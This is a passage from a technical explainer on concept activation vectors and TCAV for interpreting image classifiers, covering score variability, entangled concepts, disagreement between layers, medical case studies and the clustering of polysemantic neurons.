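Even random pictures yield a CAV, so a single TCAV score may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same concept pictures but a new batch of random pictures each time. Each run gives a new CAV and a new TCAV score. Meaningless CAVs are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so their scores should average 0.5.

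A two-sided t-test then compares the average score $\bar{T}$ with 0.5. If the scores of $m$ runs have standard deviation $s_T$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s_T / \sqrt{m}}$$

Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They count two hypotheses, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. They discard any concept that fails the test.

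With so many runs, even a small effect can pass the test. If 500 runs average 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.3, then $t$ is about 3 and the p-value is about 0.003, well below the threshold, although 0.54 is barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The test also can't detect faults in the concept pictures, because every run uses the same ones. If all the pictures of chief executives show suits, the suits will influence all 500 CAVs.

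### The 2018 evidence

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and the later classifier Inception-v3. Many results matched common sense. The colour red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Dots also scored highly for zebras in one layer, mixed4a, but failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, stripes always ranked highest. The same experiments found that arms matter for dumbbells.

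Other results pointed to social biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the category "apron", although neither network had learned gender as a category. TCAV also supported an earlier observation that image classifiers associate ping-pong balls with people of a particular race. This association grew stronger towards the final layer, while stripes affected the zebra score in earlier layers. These scores show that the output rises along a direction fitted to pictures of certain people, but not whether it rises because of the people themselves or something that tends to appear with them.

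No one knew independently what the network relied on in any of these cases, so Kim and colleagues built a case where they could find out approximately. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each one. In the first version, the caption always named the right category. In others, each caption had a set probability, such as 30 per cent, of being replaced by a random word. They trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

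To see whether each network had learned to use the picture or the caption, they tested it on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the picture. They then computed TCAV scores with one CAV for the picture content and another for the caption. They fitted the caption CAV to captioned images in which they had shuffled the pixels outside the caption. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture at every level of caption noise, and the picture concept had the higher TCAV score. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture concept.

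This is the most direct support for TCAV in the 2018 paper. It covers only four networks and a choice between two very different concepts, so it does not show that TCAV can separate concepts as similar as stripes and zigzags.

Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how strongly it affects the output. They recruited 50 people online and showed them maps from two methods, for networks with either no caption noise or complete caption noise. Each person worked on a single network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of category and method. In each task, they saw four pictures with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were.

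Participants correctly identified the more important concept from the saliency maps only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one saliency method led people to the correct answer, the other did not. Participants did not see any TCAV scores, however, so the study shows a weakness of saliency maps but does not show that people would draw better conclusions from TCAV.

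Finally, Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade. This was consistent with a known error, in which the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1. The score suggested a plausible cause for the error, but Kim and colleagues did not report a repaired network that would confirm it.

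In an appendix, Kim and colleagues describe a small experiment with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. The network classified both a picture of noise and a slightly altered picture of something else as zebras with almost complete confidence, but their TCAV scores were distributed differently from those of real zebra pictures. Kim and colleagues suggest that this difference might one day help to detect such attacks.

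### Why the score changes between runs

An analyst who repeats a TCAV test with new random pictures may get a score of 0.7 the first time and 0.5 the second. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) investigate whether using more random pictures would solve this. They prove that, under mild conditions, more random examples reduce the variation in each sensitivity at the same rate as in the CAV. Their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text combinations are consistent with this result.

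In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as Wenkmann and Garreau increased the number of random examples from 10 to 300. They attribute this to borderline points, inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV can turn such a sensitivity from negative to positive, which adds one input to the number counted as positive. Because all the inputs share one CAV, many sensitivities can change sign together.

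Schnoor and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model. For a fixed picture, let the computed sensitivity follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples behind the CAV. The probability that it comes out positive is

$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table gives this probability for a neutral concept, a weak one and a stronger one.

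| Examples | $\mu/\sigma = 0$ | $\mu/\sigma = 0.05$ | $\mu/\sigma = 0.2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 1,600 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

For the stronger concept, 100 examples are nearly enough to determine the sign reliably. The weak concept requires 16 times as many for the same reliability. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the estimated sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, regardless of the number of examples.

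To get more stable scores, Kim and colleagues averaged the scores of many runs. Schnoor and colleagues call the method Multi-TCAV when the runs divide a fixed set of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it for stable scores because the variance of the average over $s$ independent runs falls in proportion to $1/s$. They advise using as many examples as possible for a single CAV only when the direction itself matters, for example in correcting a bias.

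Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the examples makes each CAV noisier. With $N/s$ examples per run, the expected score for a picture becomes $\Phi(\sqrt{N/s}\,\mu/\sigma)$, which is closer to 0.5. If $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma = 2$, a single CAV from all the examples gives an expected score of 0.98, while five CAVs from a fifth of the examples each give 0.81. By the same formulas, splitting reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.05 for a neutral concept, but raises it from 0.022 to 0.030 for the concept in this example. Averaging helps most with concepts that have little effect, and it makes clear effects look weaker than they are.

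### Replacing the count with a smooth function

Schnoor and colleagues' method, α-TCAV, keeps a single CAV but changes how much each picture counts. A picture with sensitivity $S$ contributes $\Phi(\alpha S)$ instead of 0 or 1. A strongly positive sensitivity still contributes almost 1 and a strongly negative one almost 0, but a sensitivity near zero contributes about one half. $\alpha$ sets how steep the transition is. As $\alpha$ grows, the method approaches the ordinary count, and as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, every picture's contribution approaches one half.

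A single $\alpha$ would not suit a whole class, because the same uncertainty in the CAV affects some sensitivities more than others. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the CAV and $z_i$ is the gradient for picture $i$, the standard deviation of the picture's sensitivity is

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{z_i^{\top} \Sigma\, z_i}$$

Schnoor and colleagues divide each sensitivity by its own standard deviation and average the results over the $m$ pictures of the class:

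$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa \frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

They derive two values for $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the picture's true sensitivity is positive, if the normal model holds and all values seemed equally plausible beforehand. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as Multi-TCAV with $s$ runs, and its variance is never larger. For a neutral concept and a single picture, the variance is about a third lower.

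For the five zebras, suppose the two entries of the CAV vary independently between samples, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then $\tau_i$ is 0.2 times the length of the gradient.

| Photograph | $S_i$ | $\tau_i$ | $S_i/\tau_i$ | Count | Smooth, $\kappa = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
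| 4 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 3.73 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.22 | −0.89 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Average | | | | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Photographs 1 and 4 have almost the same sensitivity, but the sign is much more certain for photograph 4 because its gradient is short, so noise in the CAV hardly affects the sensitivity. The smooth score accounts for how reliable each sign is. It still does not measure how strongly the concept affects the output, because multiplying a gradient by ten multiplies both $S_i$ and $\tau_i$ by ten and leaves the score unchanged.

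The smooth score can be more stable than the ordinary TCAV score when the CAV moves. If a new sample turned the CAV by 9 degrees towards the axis of neuron 1, the sensitivity of photograph 2 would become slightly positive. The ordinary score would jump from 0.6 to 0.8, while the smooth score would rise from 0.65 to 0.71.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds with labelled attributes. They used a pretrained ResNet-18 with a nonlinear final stage, because a linear one would have given all the birds of a species the same sensitivity. For ten attributes and ten species, they drew 250 CAVs at each of three sample sizes, from 40 to 400 examples, and compared α-TCAV with Multi-TCAV using five runs. The version of α-TCAV designed to match Multi-TCAV produced nearly the same average scores with less variance, and the ordinary count varied most. All the methods ranked the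 concepts in nearly the same order, so an analyst who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most would gain little from switching to α-TCAV.

The experiments also revealed an error that smoothing cannot fix. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV computed from all the pictures partly reflects which species they show. Schnoor and colleagues computed a second set of reference directions by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. The share of positive sensitivities sometimes differed considerably between the two references. The version with $\kappa = 1$ agreed best with the first reference, while the more cautious version generally agreed better with the second. Both references are CAVs, so neither comparison shows that the network uses the attribute.

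They advise using all the examples to estimate one CAV and its covariance. When the CAV is a difference of means, $\tau_i^2$ is easy to compute. One projects the examples onto a picture's gradient, computes the variance within each group, divides each variance by the size of its group and adds the two results. This advice only partly conflicts with Wenkmann and Garreau's, because their argument for several runs applies to the ordinary count, and α-TCAV removes the sharp threshold that makes those runs necessary.

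### Disagreement between layers and the cost of testing

An analyst must also choose a layer, and the same concept can score highly in one layer and not in the next. Aslam and colleagues measured how closely layers near the end of a network agree. They define the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the absolute difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. For a single concept with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the agreement would be 0.8.

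The paper that introduces E-TCAV compares scores at the penultimate layer with scores at each of the five layers before it. It tests three image classifiers on four image datasets, using a difference of means as the CAV. Agreement exceeded 0.75 in 45 of the 60 comparisons. In the language model RoBERTa, tested on toxic comments from Wikipedia, agreement was perfect for all five layers. Based on these results, E-TCAV computes the score at the penultimate layer and uses it in place of the scores for the last few layers.

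Some of this agreement follows from arithmetic. In ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, the penultimate layer is the last convolutional layer averaged over positions. Because averaging is linear, it turns the difference of means at one layer into the difference of means at the next, so the sensitivities at the two layers must have the same sign. Excluding these eight comparisons, 37 of the other 52 exceed 0.75.

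The exceptions are large. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, agreement fell to 0.66 one layer further back and to 0.24 in the earliest layer tested. For DenseNet-121 on portraits of celebrities, agreement was only 0.20 in the layer immediately before the penultimate one. Aslam and colleagues recommend SVMs instead for ImageNet, because SVMs had better agreement there in most layers. A stand-in that returns only 0 or 1 also cannot reproduce an intermediate score.

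The choice of estimator markedly affected stability. One test used a network that distinguishes blond hair from other hair. Very few blond people in the training portraits wear neckties, so a necktie should count in favour of "not blond". The difference of means gave a score of 1 in all 30 runs for every layer tested. With SVMs, scores in the last convolutional layer of Inception-v3 averaged 0.533, with a standard deviation of 0.507. Each run there can only return 0 or 1, so 16 runs found a positive effect and 14 did not. The difference of means produced a lower standard deviation in 11 of the 13 combinations of dataset and network.

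*GCAV* (2025) addresses the disagreement differently, by using a single global CAV for all layers, and reports that scores vary less from layer to layer. More consistent scores are easier to report, but their consistency is not evidence that they are correct.

E-TCAV also saves computation. An ordinary test needs a gradient for every picture in the class, but E-TCAV needs only one dot product at the penultimate layer, between the CAV and the class's weights. The measured savings were modest, about 12 to 32 per cent of the running time, because E-TCAV still has to run the examples through the network and compute the CAV.

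### Use in medicine

The retinopathy experiment suggested that TCAV could help doctors, but it has since been used mostly in research and development. Heat maps remain more popular. The review *Explainable AI in healthcare* found that the most common method in medical imaging was Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of a picture that influenced the output. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found only six studies in which clinicians had evaluated concept-based explanations of any kind, though the results were promising.

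One obstacle to using TCAV is the need for labelled examples. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 studies of networks that analyse tissue samples. They conclude that researchers underuse TCAV and similar methods because expert labels are expensive and experts often disagree about them.

TCAV has come closest to clinical use as a check on a finished product. In *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) used it to evaluate software that detects a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram. The data came from a trial meant to support the software's approval in South Korea, and several of the researchers work for its manufacturer. They tested nine electrocardiogram patterns that doctors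 already associate with heart failure. Left bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to the left side of the heart, had a TCAV score of 0.984, which shows that the software responds to the pattern in the expected direction. The analysis was retrospective, and doctors did not use the scores to treat patients.

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) asked five gastroenterologists to judge several kinds of explanation for a network that detects abnormalities in images of the gut. Three viewed the TCAV scores positively and two negatively. One found the scores useful for checking whether the network attends to the right things, while another thought they contained too little information. Storås and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations was ready for clinical use, but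 that developers could benefit from them.

TCAV also missed a dependence in their study. The concept "polyp" scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones in all 20 runs, while the concept "instrument" failed the significance test. Storås and colleagues then pasted instruments into images that had none. Accuracy fell from 0.943 to 0.783 on abnormal images and rose from 0.949 to 0.967 on normal ones, so the instruments made the network more likely to call an image normal. They had applied TCAV to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-152, where each run can normally return only 0 or 1, and a modest effect combined with a noisy CAV could easily have produced 0 in some runs and 1 in others. Storås and colleagues suspect that the classifier estimated the direction for instruments poorly.

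## Checking what else a concept direction responds to

A CAV is named after the concept its pictures were chosen to show, but the direction can also include anything that tends to accompany that concept, such as the grass that appeared with stripes in the earlier example. Using more pictures reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't remove a difference that appears in every sample.

### Stripes that are usually red

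Suppose that 80 per cent of the striped examples are red, and so are 20 per cent of the counterexamples. Stripes shift the activations by $s$, redness shifts them by $r$, and the two shifts add. Everything else averages to $b$ in both groups. The group means are then

$$m_1 = b + s + 0.8r \qquad m_0 = b + 0.2r$$

and their difference is $s + 0.6r$.

Let $s$ be one unit along neuron 1 and $r$ one unit along neuron 2, so that the CAV is (0.86, 0.51). Suppose a category's score equals the activation of neuron 2, so it depends only on redness. Its gradient is (0, 1) for every picture, so every sensitivity is 0.51 and the TCAV score for stripes is 1. The true direction of stripes, (1, 0), would give a sensitivity of zero. The false result passes the significance test easily because every run includes roughly the same share of red pictures.

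How much red enters the CAV depends on the counterexamples as much as on the striped pictures.

| Red counterexamples | Difference of means | Sensitivity of the red-only score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $s + 0.6r$ | 0.51 |
| 80% | $s$ | 0 |
| 100% | $s - 0.2r$ | −0.20 |

With the same network and striped pictures, changing the non-concept examples can make stripes seem to raise the score, lower it or have no effect. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) derive the expected CAV when it is computed as a difference of means, and warn that it can depend strongly on a "rather arbitrary" choice of non-concept examples. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar problem beyond CAVs, where different probe datasets lead to very different explanations of the same network.

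If the pictures are labelled for both concepts, an analyst can compare striped red pictures with plain red ones, and striped non-red pictures with plain non-red ones. Both comparisons give $s$. *ConceptBasis* (2026) applies this idea to many concepts at once by regressing on all the concept labels jointly. Its example of the problem is a direction for aeroplanes that also captures sky. The remedy works only for labelled concepts, and only if some pictures show one concept without the other.

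### Entanglement in the Elements dataset

With natural photographs, nobody has a full list of what the examples share or what the network ought to use. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) therefore introduces a synthetic dataset called Elements. Each picture contains four objects, and each object has one of six colours, one of five shapes and one of three textures (solid, spotted or striped). A simpler version has three colours and four shapes. The categories are combinations such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles". A network can't recognise a striped triangle just by finding stripes somewhere in the picture, because the stripes may belong to another object. A small convolutional network reached 99.98 per cent accuracy on the standard version, so it must have learned the relevant concepts.

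Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV $v_1$ entangled with a second concept if

$$a^{+} \cdot v_1 > a^{-} \cdot v_1$$

for every activation vector $a^{+}$ from a picture that shows the second concept and every $a^{-}$ from a picture that doesn't. Few real cases would meet such a strict condition for every pair. In practice, they compute about 30 CAVs per concept, each with different random pictures, and compare the average cosine similarity between concepts.

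They trained networks on three versions of the simpler dataset. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely, and the CAVs for red and triangle showed no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles could be red, and their similarity was slightly positive. In the third, all triangles were red as well, and the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

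Entanglement also changed the TCAV scores. For the category "striped triangles", only stripes and triangle scored highly across several layers in the first network. In the second network, red did too. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the second network used colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. This argument is not conclusive, because every red object in that dataset is a triangle, so the network could have used red as extra evidence without making any mistakes. The same overlap would have made the CAV for red misleading whether or not the network used colour.

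CAVs for concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarity. A CAV for red also meant "not green" and "not blue". Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents exclusive concepts, but the choice of counterexamples can produce the same effect. Suppose three equally common colours shift the activations by equal amounts at right angles. Pictures of red objects minus random pictures then give

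$$r - \tfrac{1}{3}(r + g + b) = \tfrac{1}{3}(2r - g - b)$$

The corresponding vector for green has a cosine similarity of −0.5 with the one for red, although red and green themselves don't overlap. With six colours the similarity would be only −0.2, and the negative similarities were weaker in the six-colour version of Elements. So a direction, like a neuron, can respond to several things without superposition.

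On ImageNet photographs, the concepts closest to "sidewalk" were bicycle, road and hedge. Many of the example hedges stood beside a path or road.

Editing an image with an entangled CAV can also change features other than the intended one. In celebrity portraits, beards and neckties occur mostly on men, and Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that the difference-of-means CAVs for the two concepts point in similar directions. When they moved a portrait along the necktie direction in an image-generating network, this also added moustaches and eyeglasses. They then fitted all the CAVs together, with a penalty on any pair that was not at right angles. With a moderate penalty, the CAVs became almost perpendicular and separated the concepts about as well as before, and adding a necktie changed the face much less. A very strong penalty made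 the CAVs much worse at separating the concepts.

The penalty would fix the red and striped case, where the true directions are perpendicular. But if two concepts shift the activations in overlapping directions, as beards and moustaches might, forcing their CAVs apart moves at least one CAV away from its true direction.

### Why one vector cannot have the same effect at two layers

An analyst might expect the CAVs for stripes at two successive layers to be two versions of one direction. Nicolson and colleagues make this idea precise. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activation vector $a_1$ at one layer into $a_2$ at a later one. The CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if

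$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

for every input. Adding $v_1$ at the earlier layer must have exactly the same effect as adding $v_2$ at the later one.

A single ReLU already breaks this condition. Suppose that $v_1$ adds 1 to the number entering the unit.

| Number entering the unit | Output before | Output after adding 1 | Change in output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
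| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the later layer, $v_2$ adds the same number for every input, but to match $v_1$, that number would have to be 1, 0.5 and 0 at once. The two vectors can be consistent only if the unit is always on, which makes it linear.

Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a differentiable function $f$, consistent vectors exist only when $f$ is linear, or is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats exactly with every step of $v_1$. A network could in principle learn a function with such a repeating part, but they think its period is unlikely to match a CAV.

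To test how closely CAVs from different layers match in practice, Nicolson and colleagues measured the length of the difference between the two sides of the equation, using steps about 1 per cent as long as a typical activation vector. For stripes in a ResNet-50, even a vector optimised to match the earlier layer's CAV left some error. Ordinary CAVs left more, and CAVs fitted to random pictures left more still. The directions for stripes at different layers are therefore related but not equivalent. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that they capture different aspects of the concept. When they generated images to excite the CAVs for "car", earlier layers produced box-like shapes and later layers recognisable sections of cars.

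TCAV scores can therefore differ between layers even without sampling noise. In one Elements network, crosses had a positive influence on "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the CAVs at both layers were more than 93 per cent accurate. In the ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence on tigers and leopards at the last layer tested, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to stripes.

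Nicolson and colleagues measure how common such conflicts are with a score that is 1 when all layers give the same sign for a concept's influence and 0 when they split evenly. The score averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for 16 concepts and six categories in the ResNet-50. On average, more than nine in ten layers gave the majority sign. But 23 per cent of the combinations on Elements and 14 per cent in the ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite sign to the rest.

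The global CAV in *GCAV* can't settle such conflicts, because its training directly penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores.

### Directions that depend on position

Because a CAV usually has a separate weight for each pattern detector at each position, it can represent "stripes on the left" if the stripes in all the examples are on the left. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV spatially dependent if pictures with the concept in one place always have higher projections onto it than pictures with the concept in another.

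To make this visible, they compute a spatial norm for each position $(h, w)$ from the CAV's weights for all the detectors $d$ at that position:

$$n_{h,w} = \sqrt{\sum_d v_{h,w,d}^2}$$

A position with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to the conceptual sensitivity. When the examples showed stripes in all parts of the picture, the norms averaged over many CAVs were even across positions. When the researchers greyed out the middle or the edges of the example photographs, the norms shifted towards the part that remained visible. Individual CAVs had uneven norms even when nothing was greyed out, because each set of random pictures introduced its own pattern, so a map from a single CAV isn't enough.

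They then trained a network on a version of Elements with categories such as "striped triangles on the left". CAVs for stripes on the left and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores for this category, while the scores for the same concepts on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. The network's response to a concept therefore changed with the concept's position, which means the network was not translation invariant. An ordinary CAV for stripes also scored highly, but it could not have revealed this dependence on position. Early results from a vision transformer, which has no convolutional layers, showed a similar but much smaller difference in TCAV scores.

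### Skin lesions and the choice of negative examples

Nicolson and colleagues tried these checks on a medical task modelled on an earlier study by Yan and others, whose data are not public. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma in skin photographs, then computed CAVs for 12 clinical concepts and three possible shortcuts (dark corners, dark borders and rulers). The clinical labels come in groups of three, such as regular, irregular or absent vascular structures in a lesion.

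With random skin images as negative examples, the clinical CAVs were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, and guessing would give 50. Using images labelled "absent" instead raised this to 60 to 75 per cent. CAVs for the shortcuts, which are visually simpler, reached 80 to 90 per cent.

The gain in accuracy came with a change in what the CAVs represented. With "absent" images as negatives, the CAVs for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" were each other's closest match, although one would expect opposites to have unusually dissimilar CAVs. Their similarity was only 0.11, but the CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of zero or less with every other concept's CAV. Several other pairs of opposites showed the same pattern, which disappeared with random negatives.

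Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the two CAVs are similar because they share the same negative examples, images without vessels. If visible vessels shift the activations by $p$, a regular arrangement adds $g$ and an irregular one adds $i$, then subtracting the activations for the negative examples gives $p + g$ and $p + i$. Both CAVs therefore partly represent the presence of vessels. Comparing regular with irregular images would cancel $p$, but would give only a relative CAV, which contrasts the two arrangements instead of representing each one separately.

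This problem was not apparent from the TCAV scores. Many of the scores were consistent across layers, and they were similar with either set of negatives. Irregular features scored highly for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, but plausible scores are weak evidence when the analyst already knows which answer to expect. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set can support an interpretation, because one produces CAVs that barely detect their concepts and the other produces CAVs that seem to represent something else.

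The CAVs for shortcuts were more trustworthy, though some gave inconclusive results. The CAV for dark borders concentrated on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the examples hardly changed this pattern, but it made the shortcut CAVs more accurate and produced significant scores at more layers. After flipping, there was weak evidence that the network used dark corners. Rulers appeared to raise the melanoma score at one layer and lower it at another. The CAVs at these two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the results gave no reason to favour either layer.

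### Dividing a layer's variance among correlated concepts

All these CAVs are computed for one concept at a time. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts. Its method, ICON, needs a set of pictures with labels for every concept and for the outcome that the network predicts.

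1. Record the activation vectors at one layer and rescale every neuron and every label to the same variance.
2. Find the weighted combination of labels and the direction in activation space that vary together most strongly. This technique is called partial least squares. Subtract what the pair accounts for and repeat until a new pair would add less than 1 per cent.
3. For each pair, rank the labels by their squared weights. Use them one after another to predict the projections onto the direction, and credit each label only with the variance that the labels before it did not explain.
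4. Add up each label's credit over all the pairs, as a share of the layer's total variance. Report the rest as unexplained.

We can use the red and striped pictures again, with groups of equal size, so that the two labels have a correlation of 0.6. We ignore the outcome here and assume that the layer has a single neuron.

| What the neuron represents | Labels supplied | Red | Stripes | Unexplained |
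| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red only | red, stripes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Red only | stripes | not tested | 36% | 64% |
| Red plus 0.9 times stripes | red, stripes | 82% | 18% | 0% |

In the first row, ICON avoids the CAV's mistake. In the second, nobody labelled redness, so its effect is again attributed to stripes, although the large unexplained share is a warning. The third row shows a drawback of the ranking. Red ranks first by a small margin, so ICON assigns it all the variance that the two concepts share, which makes stripes seem far less important than they are. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms, since the data don't determine how to divide shared variance. A low ICON score therefore doesn't rule a concept out.

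The researchers first tested ICON on 90 small networks trained on simulated images. Only 15 of the 100 concepts affected the images, and they could calculate each concept's true share of a layer's variance. On an error scale from 0 to 1, ICON scored 0.34 and 0.22 at two internal layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the final output, a standard regression measure did slightly better, scoring 0.14 to ICON's 0.15. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CAVs and classifiers because their scores were never meant to be shares of variance.

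The second test used VGG16 networks that classify skin lesions. Rane and colleagues pasted the dark rim of a microscope lens onto between 0 and 90 per cent of the melanoma training images. As this percentage rose, the share of importance that ICON assigned to the rim at the output grew from about zero to 43 per cent. They also tested the network trained without the rim, using images in which the rim's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the rim less than 1 per cent in the last two layers every time, while a linear classifier assigned it up to 12 per cent. For a timestamp that was absent from all the networks' training images, difference-of-means CAVs gave about 9 per cent, and classifier-based CAVs varied between 0.5 and 11 per cent.

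These percentages leave out the unexplained variance. In the two networks for which Rane and colleagues report it, the unexplained share was about 80 per cent or more at every hidden layer.

It was not known which concepts two networks trained on brain scans relied on, so ICON's results for them needed follow-up tests. One network identified binge drinkers with 60 per cent accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to the person's sex. When the network was retrained on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The other network estimated age with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed 77 per cent of the variance in its output to age and left 22 per cent unexplained. A linear classifier or regression also ranked employment status and sex highly, but two independent tests found no evidence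 that the network relied on sex beyond its connection with age. Only one of the tests was feasible for employment status, and it found no such evidence either.

ICON detects only linear relationships, so its unexplained share could reflect either a missing concept or one that the layer represents nonlinearly. It also measures what varies in a layer, not what the output depends on. Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept through several layers to see whether it persists to the output, then testing any suspicion directly, as they did for the concept of sex.

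### Four checks on a CAV

Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers that apply CAVs to medical images and common vision datasets and found that almost none had checked for these problems. Their recommendations and the skin-lesion case suggest running the checks in the following order.

1. Compare the CAVs with one another. Include concepts that might accompany the one of interest, and pairs whose relationship is known. It is a bad sign if opposites are unusually similar, or if a supposedly independent concept is a close match. Low similarity is not proof of a single meaning. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that changing a language model's activations along one feature often affects many concepts, even when the feature seems to respond to only one.
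2. Vary the negative examples. Try random pictures, pictures that lack the concept but are otherwise similar, and pictures that share a suspected companion such as redness. The label is unsafe if the CAV's closest neighbours change or its TCAV score switches sides.
3. Repeat the test at several layers where the CAV is accurate on new pictures. Nicolson and colleagues required at least 90 per cent accuracy in their main experiments. Significant scores with opposite signs mean that there is no single answer for the network as a whole.
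4. Move the concept around the image. Fit separate CAVs to examples with the concept in different places, and map the spatial norms averaged over many runs. For a concept that can occur anywhere, an uneven map points to biased examples or a network that treats positions differently.

Nicolson and colleagues still see a use for CAVs, because the same properties can provide information about the network. CAVs for a concept on the left and right of an image can show whether the network responds to it equally in both places, and similarities between CAVs can reveal associations the network has learned. But an analyst has to separate these from associations in the examples. They could, for instance, replace the images of roadside hedges with images of hedges in open fields. If the CAV for hedges still resembled the one for sidewalks, the association would more likely come from the network.

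## Splitting a neuron with several meanings into separate directions

All the methods so far start with a concept that someone has named and illustrated with examples. They are little help with a polysemantic neuron, because nobody knows all its meanings in advance. An analyst might guess that a neuron detects apples and compute a CAV for apples without discovering that the neuron also responds to sports photographs. O'Mahony and colleagues instead start from the neuron and look for its meanings in the images that activate it most. They call the resulting directions concept vectors.

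### From top images to concept vectors

For a chosen neuron in a trained image classifier, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the whole dataset through the network and record each image's activation vector, averaged over positions.
2. Take the 100 images that activate the chosen neuron most.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance between the activation vectors of these images.
4. Apply agglomerative clustering, which starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Stop when the next merge would exceed a distance threshold, and count the clusters that remain.
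5. Run k-means clustering with that number of clusters. K-means assigns each image to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the mean of its images, and repeats.
6. Remove outliers that are unlike the rest of their cluster, and discard any cluster with fewer than five images.
7. Average the remaining activation vectors in each cluster and scale the result to length 1.

If cluster $C_j$ contains images with activation vectors $a_i$, its concept vector is

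$$v_j = \frac{m_j}{\lVert m_j \rVert}, \qquad m_j = \frac{1}{|C_j|} \sum_{i \in C_j} a_i$$

The method clusters twice because k-means requires the number of clusters in advance, and the agglomerative step determines that number. K-means then provides cluster centres, which make outliers easy to identify.

A concept vector is an average over the images in a cluster. Unlike a difference of means, it has nothing subtracted, so it includes whatever those images share with images in general.

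### How the threshold sets the number of meanings

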